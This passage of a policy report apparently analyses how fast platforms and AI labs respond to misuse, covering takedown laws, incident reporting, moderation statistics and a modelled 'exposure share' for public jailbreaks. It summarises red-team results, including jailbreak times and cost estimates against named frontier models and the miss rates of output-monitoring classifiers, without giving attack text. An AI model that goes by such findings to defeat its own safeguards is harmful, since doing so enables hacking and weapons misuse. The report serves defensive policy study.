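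The American deadline starts only when the person shown in an intimate image, or a representative, asks the platform to remove it. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires a signed request that identifies the image and states that its publication was not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies", so a new fake made from the same photo would need a separate request. The act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual activity, so it would not cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made.

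The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this rule. The FTC (2026) sent reminders to 15 large companies, then opened a website for complaints when enforcement began on May 19, 2026. Newsroom America also lists later warning letters to a dozen websites. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC (2026) tells platforms to be ready to show that they comply, for example by giving each request a tracking number. But the Act doesn't require them to publish their removal times, so outsiders can't check how often they meet the deadline.

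India announced shorter deadlines for platforms on February 10, 2026, and they took effect ten days later (Bar and Bench, 2026). According to PTC News (2026), platforms now have three hours to act on a government or court order, down from 36. They have two hours to act on a complaint about AI-generated obscene content, particularly if it misuses someone's identity.

The volume of orders makes the three-hour deadline demanding. Sinha (2026) reports in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* that government agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026. That is roughly 1,950 a day, or about 240 every three hours if they arrived evenly. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its legal immunity for what users post.

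### When a developer must report an incident

California's SB 53 generally requires a developer to report misuse of its model only if it results in catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Other reportable incidents include the theft of a model's files if it leads to injury or death. The Grok images and the 2025 espionage campaign probably would not have qualified. New York's law uses a similar definition but sets a shorter deadline.

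The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes serious harm to health or property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it might cover a wave of sexualised images. Developers can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases. According to the Future of Life Institute, the developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Act also has reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but the EU has postponed these duties until at least December 2027.

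A reporting deadline does little to shorten a fast wave of misuse. If xAI had learned of the Grok problem on January 2 and had 15 days to report it, the report would have been due on January 17, three days after X introduced its main restriction. Reports are more useful when misuse is slower, because an authority can warn other companies or potential victims while it continues.

Nobody outside the authorities can yet tell whether developers report on time. SB 53 keeps individual reports confidential, and California does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Few companies seem to have publicly prepared for these laws before they took effect. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

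### Does any law set a time for fixing a model?

China has come closest to setting a deadline for correcting a model that generates illegal content. Article 14 of its rules on generative AI requires a provider that finds such content to stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. The April 2023 draft gave providers three months to prevent the model from generating the content again. The final version dropped this limit and requires only that they act promptly.

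In the EU, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk from one of the most capable models, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It would have to set a deadline in each case. The US government took a similar step in June 2026 when it used export controls against Fable 5, but the order effectively required Anthropic to withdraw the model rather than patch it by a deadline.

A single repair deadline would be hard to choose because ten days would be more than enough for many classifier updates but too short for a flaw that needs a new kind of defence. A law could instead require a temporary restriction within hours and set no deadline for the permanent fix. This would resemble Anthropic's approach to biology questions at Fable 5's launch, and would burden legitimate users in the same way.

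The EU's ban on nudification apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, started to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission. The ban gives companies no grace period after a complaint, so a company that offers an undressing tool can break the law before any victim notices a picture. Companies that breach the AI Act's prohibitions face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban's effect on general image generators that people misuse will depend largely on enforcement, and there is no record of enforcement after three days.

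Minnesota has also banned nudification technology, and xAI is challenging the law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) calls undressing apps harmful but argues that Minnesota's law is so broad that it violates free speech. A ban avoids the delay of waiting for complaints, but legislators have to define in advance which tools are illegal.

### What a clock that starts at notice leaves out

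All the removal deadlines in the table start when someone contacts the platform, so they limit only the remediation time. A platform can meet them even if the post had already been online for months.

Suppose someone posts a fake nude on Monday at 9 a.m. The woman in it finds out on Thursday at 9 a.m. and immediately sends a valid request, and the platform removes the picture 47 hours later. The platform has met the American deadline of 48 hours from the request, but the picture was online for 119 hours. Even a picture that is removed quickly can spread widely first. The best-known fake of Taylor Swift drew 45 million views in the 17 hours before X removed it, and that response would have met a 48-hour deadline.

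The same problem affects incident reports. A developer that discovers a misuse 90 days after it began and reports it 15 days later has met California's deadline, even though 105 days have passed. A developer that monitors its model poorly may never discover the incident, so the reporting period never starts. Reporting rules could require the estimated start date as well as the date of discovery, which would at least show how long detection took.

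### How quickly platforms act on reports

The best data on platforms' performance concern illegal hate speech in the EU. The Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline for ordinary notices, but large platforms have signed a code of conduct promising to review at least half of the notices from designated monitoring groups within 24 hours.

TikTok appears to do much better than that. Global Dating Insights' *TikTok Publishes First Report on EU Hate Speech Removal* (2026) summarises the company's figures for the second half of 2025. TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech, responded in a median of 3.05 hours and reviewed 88.7 percent of the flagged content within 24 hours.

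The European Commission ran an outside test in November and December 2025, in which monitoring groups reported more than 2,000 cases. Some groups reported posts as ordinary users, and others used channels that platforms reserve for trusted partners. *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), from INACH, the network of anti-hate groups that coordinated the test, gives results for five platforms.

| Platform | Assessed within 24 hours | No sign of assessment | Removed after an ordinary report | Removed after a trusted partner's report |
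|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| TikTok | 77% | 19% | 62% | 67% |
| Facebook | 72% | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| X | 55% | 41% | 53% | 53% |
| YouTube | 20% | 74% | 27% | No data |

The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) concluded that the platforms had kept their promise to review most notices within 24 hours. INACH's figure for YouTube seems to contradict this, probably because the two count different cases. Every platform except X disputed many of the reports or classed them as errors, often because the groups had used the wrong reporting channel. Excluding such reports may be fair when judging whether a company kept its promise. But a victim who picks the wrong form also waits, and INACH's members described most platforms' reporting tools as complex and opaque.

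The platforms had agreed to take part in the test, so they may have been unusually attentive. INACH's *DigiQ's Report on Notice and Action mechanism under Article 16* describes an earlier test by the Slovak group digiQ, which had much worse results. Facebook removed 6.1 percent of the reported posts and Instagram 12.1 percent, and neither reviewed any within 24 hours. Platforms may work harder when regulators are watching, but the difference doesn't prove it, because digiQ tested only Slovak content and the official test covered many countries. The reason could instead be that platforms have fewer moderators who read Slovak. In the official test, they removed none of the reported content in Maltese.

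digiQ's annual findings for 2025, quoted in INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, include the 41-day median on Facebook. They also suggest that the identity of the person reporting matters a great deal. Platforms removed over 85 percent of the illegal content that digiQ flagged through channels for expert organisations. The official test does not show a general advantage for experts, since Facebook and Instagram removed a smaller share of what trusted partners reported than of what ordinary users did. The two groups may have reported different kinds of posts.

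Researchers at the Latvian think tank Providus posed as ordinary users and sent 21 reports to Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and Facebook, but received no response, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. The sample is tiny, but it points to a weakness in published median response times, which may leave out reports that a platform never assessed.

### Fast answers that change little

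digiQ found that TikTok assessed notices in a median of half an hour, yet nearly 80 percent of the reported content stayed online, including incitement to violence. On response time alone, TikTok performed about 2,000 times better than Facebook. For most of the reported posts, the quick assessment made no difference to anyone who might see them.

The share of harm a platform prevents is roughly the share of harmful posts it removes, multiplied by the share of their harm that is still to come when it removes them. A platform that removes 20 percent of harmful posts almost immediately prevents at most about 20 percent of the harm. One that removes all of them after 30 hours, when typical Facebook news posts have already received 90 percent of their engagement, prevents only about 10 percent. The second platform might still be better for someone shown in a fake nude, who could suffer for years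 if the picture stays online.

TikTok's low removal rate in Slovakia may partly reflect which posts are left for users to report. Social Media Today reports that, of the content TikTok removed for breaking its rules, it took down 96.3 percent before any user reported it. The posts left for users to report are therefore mostly ones that its systems missed or judged acceptable, and they probably include more borderline cases. digiQ and TikTok may also disagree about what is illegal. But TikTok removed 62 percent of the posts that ordinary users reported in the official test, so borderline cases alone may not explain the low rate in Slovakia.

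### The dispute over short deadlines

Victims' groups and regulators want short deadlines because a post can do most of its harm early, and because platforms often neglect complaints unless they are forced to act. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested reporting and appeals on five large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. It concluded that the EU's rules might fail to protect users unless standards became clearer and supervision improved. Davies (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. The body found that platforms systematically failed to enforce their own hate-speech rules.

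Civil-liberties groups reply that a platform facing a short deadline and a large fine will remove lawful posts to be safe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, made this argument against the Take It Down Act. The Act protects platforms from liability for good-faith removals, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and gives the person who posted it no procedure for objecting. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises platforms to "err on the side of removing" reported deepfakes unless they are clearly lawful. This is strong evidence that platforms have an incentive to remove too much, but it doesn't show how many lawful images they have removed.

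French constitutional judges have rejected one law with a one-hour removal deadline and approved another that had better safeguards. In 2020 they struck down a law that gave platforms one hour to remove terrorist and child abuse material after a police request, and 24 hours to remove clearly illegal hate speech after a user's report. They found that it would encourage platforms to remove lawful speech. In 2022 they approved a law that applied the EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content, under which companies and users can challenge an order in court.

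Small platforms may also have nobody on duty at night. The Take It Down Act applies to most websites and apps built around user content, whatever their size. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, told EU regulators that it had not used automated means to process notices of illegal content. Staff who read each notice may make better decisions, but a company that works this way would struggle to meet a two-hour or three-hour limit. It could hire more moderators, buy automatic filters or remove everything anyone reports.

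Large platforms rely heavily on automation, and their own figures show that even a low error rate affects many people. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in three months and later restored 8.4 million of them, nearly 5 percent. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, took 93.8 percent of its actions automatically and later confirmed 97.6 percent of those as accurate. If these shares apply to all 112 million, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.5 million items automatically in six months. TikTok made most of these removals under its own rules, so the errors reflect fast moderation at scale rather than the effect of a legal deadline.

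India provides the most direct evidence about a legal change. Sinha reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items there in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. The posts Meta blocked in the autumn included birthday greetings and wedding invitations showing the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. Meta also restricted two Instagram videos about Supreme Court proceedings, which the legal news site LiveLaw (2026) has asked the Delhi High Court to restore. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, describes users who were told little about why their posts had disappeared and had few ways to object.

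India's February rules also require large platforms to automatically block anything "exactly identical" to content they have removed under a government order. Meta attributes the increase to this matching and says it is still refining its system, so the shorter deadline may not be the main cause. Meta's system may have blocked the greetings because they contained the same photo of Gandhi as a post that officials had ordered removed.

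Many of the 5.44 million items may have been copies of lawfully blocked posts, so the figure is also not a count of mistakes. Nobody has published the error rate. An official of the opposition party's youth wing asked the Delhi High Court on November 25 to strike down the matching rule. Meta opposed the request on December 3, and the court adjourned the case until January 18.

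## What response time would a frontier release need?

The response time a frontier release needs depends on the kind of harm. When harmful content spreads in public, a company has between a few hours and a few days to respond. When a single answer does the damage, the company has to block it before the user receives it, because a later patch can't undo the harm. For a weapons project that needs a model's help for weeks, fixing each public jailbreak within a day or so may be enough, but only if new ones are rare. In 2026, expert testers often found jailbreaks for hacking within hours.

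### Content that spreads

Fake nudes and false news stories do more harm the longer people make and share them. Response time therefore runs from the first misuse until the generator stops producing such content and platforms have removed the copies.

Individual posts need the faster response. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, removal prevented nearly all views if the average delay stayed below nine hours.

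The company that runs the generator has more time to respond, because a wave of fake images starts small. Suppose the number of images per hour doubles eight times before interest fades. To prevent 90 percent of the images, the company has to stop the generator within about 4.7 doublings. That is 57 hours after the start if the rate doubles every 12 hours, or 9.5 hours if it doubles every two hours. The company can't know the doubling time in advance, so it has to prepare for a fast wave.

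In the Grok wave, X would have had about three days to respond, from December 28 until the surge on December 31. It introduced its partial block after 17 days.

### Answers that no patch can take back

Working attack code is the clearest example of a single harmful output. Once someone has a copy, the code keeps working even after the lab bans their account and patches the jailbreak. The patch only prevents other people from getting similar code.

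To act in time, a safeguard must interrupt the model's answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes such a system for two of the three GPT-5.6 models. Classifiers monitor the model's internal signals as it writes. If the signals suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether to block it.

A check that acts within seconds can stop only the misuse it detects. On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases and 80.6 percent of the hacking cases. It missed nearly one in five of the hacking cases, although the model itself may refuse some of those.

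Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a comparable result for longer tasks. In 410 attempts to write attack code for a browser component, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407, after an average of 27 steps out of a possible 300. Anthropic doesn't say how much usable code the model had written by then.

Fast detection is useful even when a fast patch would not help, because a lab that discovers a harmful answer afterwards can still identify who received it and warn the likely victims.

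### Projects that need repeated help

Some misuse requires a model's help many times over weeks or months. The relevant measure is then the total time the misuser has working access, and the tolerable latency depends on when the harm occurs.

A fraud or propaganda campaign gains victims or readers every day, so stopping it a day sooner prevents some harm. Most of the harm from a weapons project comes at the end. A lab that cuts off access halfway through may prevent all of it, and a delay of several days may do no harm if the project still has months to go.

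Hacking campaigns need a much faster response than their length suggests. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude could break in and steal data within hours. A ban after two days could protect the organisations the hackers had not yet reached, but would come too late for the first victim.

### Anthropic's estimate for weapons projects

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards contains the only published numerical argument for how much exposure a lab can accept. The argument concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic assumes that a person with a basic scientific education would need dozens of answers from a model over weeks, if not months. It based this assumption on consultations with experts, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and says that solid real-world statistics on the risk don't exist.

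On these assumptions, Anthropic considers the most important danger to be a universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search and that leaves the model's abilities largely intact. It expects such a jailbreak to be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. It doesn't show a calculation, but argues that these jailbreaks are hard to find, that it would notice and fix them quickly, and that few people have a reason to look for them because the classifiers block only a narrow range of subjects. If jailbreaks were available much more often, Anthropic would consider more burdensome restrictions.

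Anthropic's safety policy at the time required the company to fix jailbreaks "promptly enough" that they would not meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to cause catastrophic harm. The policy gave no deadline in hours or days, so the estimate of 1 day in 5 to 10 is the closest thing to a target.

### Exposure share

The following formula is not Anthropic's, but it shows what the estimate requires. Let R be the number of days a public jailbreak works before a fix takes effect, and G the number of days from the fix until the next public jailbreak appears. The exposure share is the fraction of time during which a working public jailbreak is available:

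exposure share = R / (R + G).

G has to be four times R for a share of one in five, and nine times R for one in ten.

| Days a jailbreak works (R) | Gap needed for one day in five | Gap needed for one day in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 days | 9 days |
| 3 | 12 days | 27 days |
| 10 | 40 days | 90 days |

The first and last rows match the two ends of Anthropic's range for an ordinary classifier fix. R also includes the time before Anthropic learns of the jailbreak, which the range probably excludes.

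The formula assumes that only one jailbreak works at a time, so it understates exposure when jailbreaks overlap. If new jailbreaks appear at random, once every ten days on average, and each works for ten days, at least one is available about 63 percent of the time.

The same share can also mean different things to a misuser. Consider a 60-day project and a share of one in ten, which gives six days of access on average:

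- With R = 1 and G = 9, the misuser gets six separate days. A question that comes up at a random moment has to wait about four days on average.
- With R = 10 and G = 90, there is a 30 percent chance of no access at all, but a lucky misuser gets ten days in a row.

Short, scattered periods of access would seriously slow a project in which each question depends on the result of the last experiment, but would hardly slow someone who can collect questions and ask them all in one day.

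Anthropic's tests give some reason to think that one day would not be enough for an attacker. In a public challenge, testers tried to get past an earlier version of its classifiers and extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Even those who had answered seven needed at least three more hours of active work for the last one. At that pace, 36 questions would take 108 hours. But a jailbreak that works on new questions without adjustment would remove this delay, and people will presumably prefer to share such jailbreaks.

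### How quickly testers find jailbreaks

Nobody has published a measured value of G. Most of the available evidence covers how many hours of work testers needed, which is only loosely related to the number of days between public jailbreaks.

The time testers need to jailbreak a model varies widely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and over seven hours to jailbreak the second. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a 40-fold difference. The time also depends on the type of request. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the progress mainly to labs' investment in safeguards, but says his team has still broken every model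 it has tested.

The table adds the more recent results and Anthropic's 2025 challenge.

| Tester and model | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Public challenge, earlier Anthropic classifiers | Four people answered all eight chemical weapons questions | At least 33 hours each, 50 on average |
| AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 | Universal jailbreak for hacking | About 6 hours |
| AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round | Often within hours |
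| AI Security Institute, Fable 5 | Answers to single hacking questions, then parts of longer tasks | A few hours, then about two more days |
| Trajectory Labs, Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | No universal jailbreak, but one method worked on a browser attack | About five days on each |
| Public bug bounty, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal | About 1,000 hours in total |

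The 50-hour average covers only the four people who succeeded. Another 335 got past the classifiers on the first question but never finished, so a typical tester would have needed much longer.

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak took six hours to develop. CNAS calls it universal, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it got the chatbot to provide hacking tips. Suppose an equally skilled team started work after every fix and published a new jailbreak six hours later. To keep the exposure share at one in ten, the lab would have to fix each jailbreak within 40 minutes. Anthropic could barely build a new classifier in that time, let alone evaluate and deploy it. If each new jailbreak took 50 hours instead, the lab would have about five and a half hours, which is more realistic.

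This scenario is probably too pessimistic for weapons projects. The institute reports its findings to the labs instead of publishing them. The GPT-5.5 result was about hacking, whereas Anthropic's estimate is about chemical and biological weapons, for which Davies found that safeguards could be much stronger. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the institute the exact wording of its rules and showed it how the classifiers labelled each attempt, which real attackers can't see.

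The GPT-5.6 results are still worrying because the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact, and some worked on long agentic tasks. OpenAI worked to block the ones the institute reported before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. If so, fixing individual jailbreaks may not make G much longer.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is more favourable to the labs. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, using FAR.AI's automated tools. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost over $14,000. This is compatible with the UK results, because FAR.AI used a fixed set of known techniques, held some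 attacks back and didn't have comparable information about OpenAI's safeguards. FAR.AI's result suggests that amateurs would find few universal jailbreaks for these models, though experts might still find them quickly.

A nine-day gap between public jailbreaks is plausible for weapons questions on a well-defended model, but there is little evidence to support relying on it for hacking. Anthropic expects Fable 5's hacking classifiers to withstand only "several days" of continuous attack by top experts. If that means three days and the experts publish what they find, each jailbreak would have to be fixed within eight hours to keep the model exposed for no more than a tenth of the time.

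### Did testers find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5?

CNAS reports that the AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 within hours. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement on June 12, three days after the launch, that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

The institute's own summary, which Anthropic printed in the system card, mostly resolves the conflict. Within a few hours, the institute's testers got the model to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but the testers couldn't reliably make the model complete long tasks. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "universal" if it unlocks most or all hacking tasks, so both accounts can be true.

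The difference between the two results matters more for long attacks that an agent carries out than for misuse that needs only one answer. A jailbreak that works only for single questions might still produce dangerous code. The institute's summary doesn't cover how useful the answers were.

The institute was still testing when Fable 5 launched, and was changing the jailbreak in ways that might make it work on long tasks. It warned against using its times to measure Fable 5's robustness or to compare it with other models, because testing was brief and the team had to adapt its methods. Comparing Fable 5's two days with GPT-5.5's six hours would therefore be misleading.

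On June 30, Anthropic repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. This adds little evidence, since Fable 5 had been offline most of the time since its launch and the export controls had shut out the institute. FAR.AI's results from late July are better evidence, because the model was public again by then.

SecurityWeek reports that, outside the official tests, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed shortly after the launch to have obtained useful information about hacking, chemistry and explosives from Fable 5. The claim is unconfirmed. Anthropic said on June 12 that all the jailbreaks disclosed to it by then were harmless or minor. Screenshots can prove that a model answered, but they are poor evidence that the answers were accurate and complete enough to help an attacker.

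Comparable times may be harder to get for later models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the institute did not test Fable 5.1 before its release.

### A plan from one short session

Anthropic acknowledges that its main assumption might not hold if a misuser quickly gets a detailed plan from the model and then carries it out over weeks without further help. It says it can't confidently judge how likely this is, and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. It argues that someone who spends months on a project would benefit far more from continuing advice.

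In one experiment, Anthropic asked 24 people with a scientific background but no experience in biology to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus, spending up to 16 hours over two or three days. A third had only internet search, a third had a model without safeguards, and a third had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied a known jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

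The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with internet search, which supports Anthropic's view that jailbreaks often make a model much less useful. But the group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than both in the same 16 hours. A jailbreak that left the model's abilities intact might therefore help substantially within a day, and an exposure share of one in ten would then offer little protection.

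The experiment had only eight people in each group, and a better written plan is still far from a working weapon. The participants did no laboratory work, which is where Anthropic expects people to need repeated advice. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that a short session is enough. To the extent that a plan is the main obstacle, the AI lab has to block the answer before the user gets it, as with attack code.

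### Private jailbreaks and weaker models

Exposure share counts only public jailbreaks. A group that finds its own and keeps it secret can use it until the lab notices, which has taken weeks or longer in other kinds of covert misuse. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the group would have to find the jailbreak well before the many other people searching for one to publish or to claim a reward. This argument is reasonable if finding a jailbreak takes a large effort, but weaker if a skilled team needs only hours, since a small group could then secretly find a new one after each fix.

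A misuser who asks dozens of questions over two months leaves far more evidence for the lab to notice than someone who asks one, and the lab can ban the account even if it hasn't yet fixed the jailbreak. For a private jailbreak, detection time is therefore likely to matter more than patching time.

An attacker can also switch to another company's model. If four equally useful models each had an exposure share of one in ten, and their jailbreaks appeared independently, at least one would be exposed about 34 percent of the time. Real models differ much more in how easily they can be jailbroken. FAR.AI estimated that its tools could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 covering every subject it tested for $58, and one for hacking alone for $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro would also cost less than $300. Some of the techniques that worked on the less protected models came from public forums.

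Shortening Fable 5's response time from ten days to one therefore does little against misuse for which Grok 4.5 is good enough. It matters most for abilities that only the strongest models have, so a lab releasing the most capable model needs to respond faster than one whose model adds nothing to what is already available.

### The defenders' clock in cybersecurity

A software company that publishes a security patch also reveals the flaw to attackers. Anthropic notes that people can sometimes build attack code from the patch alone. Organisations that haven't installed the patch are then exposed, and their risk depends on how long attackers need to turn it into an attack and how long defenders take to install it.

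AI can shorten the first of these. In the browser test mentioned above, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a vulnerable version of the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and the patch that fixed it. Without safeguards, the model gained full control of the program for more than half of the 41 flaws. It completed 78 percent of the measured steps, compared with 40 percent for Opus 4.8 and 34 percent for GPT-5.5, both older public models.

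As an invented example, suppose an organisation installs patches 14 days after their release. If attackers need ten days to write working code, the organisation is exposed for four days. If a model cuts that to one day, the organisation is exposed for 13. A fast response from the lab may not help, because an attacker who gets the code on the first day can use it until the fourteenth, whether the lab fixes the jailbreak within an hour or a week. Installing the patch on the second day would reduce the exposure from 13 days to one.

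An attack on an unknown flaw is harder to stop because there is no patch to install. Defenders can start responding only once someone tells the software's maker about the flaw. A lab that finds the flaw in its stored conversations could give that warning, so detecting it quickly again matters more than fixing the jailbreak quickly.

CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in attacks using AI since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

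This suggests that defenders can prevent most current attacks more effectively than labs can. A lab can't patch an open-weight model on an attacker's computer. It can find and ban the accounts behind resold access, but the attacker may buy another. The agency's finding applies less to the rare attacks that use an unknown flaw, because good practice might not stop them.

The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 also show the value of ordinary defences. An early version of the model took over a simulated company network with weak security in six of ten attempts. It never took over a similar network that had antivirus software and a few other basic protections, although it reached step 21 of 23. Neither network had people responding to the attack, so a real company might have stopped the model earlier. But a slightly better model may complete the last two steps.

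OpenAI argues that broad access to its models currently helps security because GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in well-protected systems, but it adds that this advantage for defenders may shrink. Anthropic's results suggest it could shrink quickly. In a test using known Firefox flaws, with some of the browser's protections removed, Mythos 5 wrote working attack code in 88.4 percent of attempts, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8.

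### Required and demonstrated response times

All the required times in the table are estimates. The demonstrated times come from the cases and tests described earlier in this report, except where the table marks a time as a company's own statement.

| Harm | Clock that matters | Required time (estimate) | Demonstrated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of fake images | First misuse until the generator stops | About 10 hours to 3 days, depending on how fast the wave grows | 17 days to a partial block for Grok on X |
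| Harmful posts on fast platforms | Posting to removal | Less than 9 hours on average | 17 hours for the best-known Taylor Swift post |
| Attack code or a complete plan from one session | Request to block | Seconds, before the user has the answer | OpenAI can pause an answer as the model writes it, but its monitoring missed about 19% of difficult hacking cases |
| Hacking campaign run through an AI agent | First misuse to ban and warning | A few hours for the first victim | Ten days of investigation in the 2025 espionage case, with bans along the way; detection time unknown |
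| Attacks on flaws that already have a patch | Patch release to installation | Possibly within a day | Outside the lab's control |
| Weapons project using public jailbreaks | Publication of a jailbreak to a fix in force | 1 day if the next one takes 9 days to appear, 40 minutes if it takes 6 hours | 1 to 10 days (Anthropic's statement); under 3 hours to build and evaluate a classifier, without deployment |
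| Weapons project using a private jailbreak | First misuse to a lasting ban | Days, and in any case before the project is complete | No published case; a researcher adapting bird flu used Claude for several weeks before discovery or a ban |

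## Does staged release buy enough time?

Staged release can give defenders a head start of months, but developers have so far fixed flaws much more slowly than AI finds them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations a model that was unusually good at hacking, and nine weeks later it released a model of similar ability, with safeguards, to the public. At the last count before that release, open-source developers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Staged release seems to have worked better for improving safeguards, because the lab controls that work itself.

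### What a stage can limit

A developer can vary who uses a model, which of its abilities they get, how much they use it, what they pay and where they are. Labs charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

| What varies | Example | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 50 organisations had Claude Mythos Preview at first | Excludes most attackers, unless someone leaks access |
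| Abilities | Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions going to a weaker model | Hinders one kind of misuse and leaves the rest of the model available |
| Volume | In early July, subscriptions covered Fable 5 for up to half of the weekly usage limit | Slows a scam that needs thousands of messages, but not someone who needs one answer |
| Price | Mythos Preview cost $125 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Mythos 5 | Deters casual misuse, but not thieves with someone else's API key |
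| Region | Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries | Works until users there find a reseller |

Developers also set prices and usage limits for commercial reasons. Anthropic said it rolled out Fable 5 to subscribers gradually because its computing capacity was limited, not because of misuse.

A stage can give the lab time to find and fix flaws in its safeguards, which requires people to attack the guarded model. It can also give outsiders time to strengthen their own defences, but they need access to the model's abilities or at least a warning of what is coming. A stage may help with only one of these. For example, if a lab's contractors privately look for jailbreaks, their work doesn't help a bank find the holes in its software.

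### GPT-2 in 2019

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing text, in four versions of increasing size because it worried that people would use the model for spam or propaganda. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), came out in February. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the pauses left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI also hoped to give society time to adapt.

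In November, OpenAI reported that people surveyed by Cornell University researchers had rated the credibility of text from GPT-2's three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small increase between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

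OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the largest model's text, but it had written in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. At 95 percent accuracy, a detector misjudges 50,000 of every million texts, compared with 1,000 at 99.9 percent. The staged release gave useful warning of the limits of detection, but after nine months there was still no adequate defence.

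OpenAI saw "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it would have had difficulty detecting misuse because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so OpenAI had no logs to search. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Conor Leahy also announced that he had replicated the model and would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI. By November, others had released larger language models. A much longer delay would therefore have achieved little.

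Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". GPT-2 is weak evidence either way, because nobody knows whether an immediate release would have caused harm. It did show that a lab could plan and complete a staged release, but OpenAI could not recall a version once people had downloaded it.

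Stability AI had less control over the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. It first let people use the model on its own servers and planned to publish the files later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked them after 12 days.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

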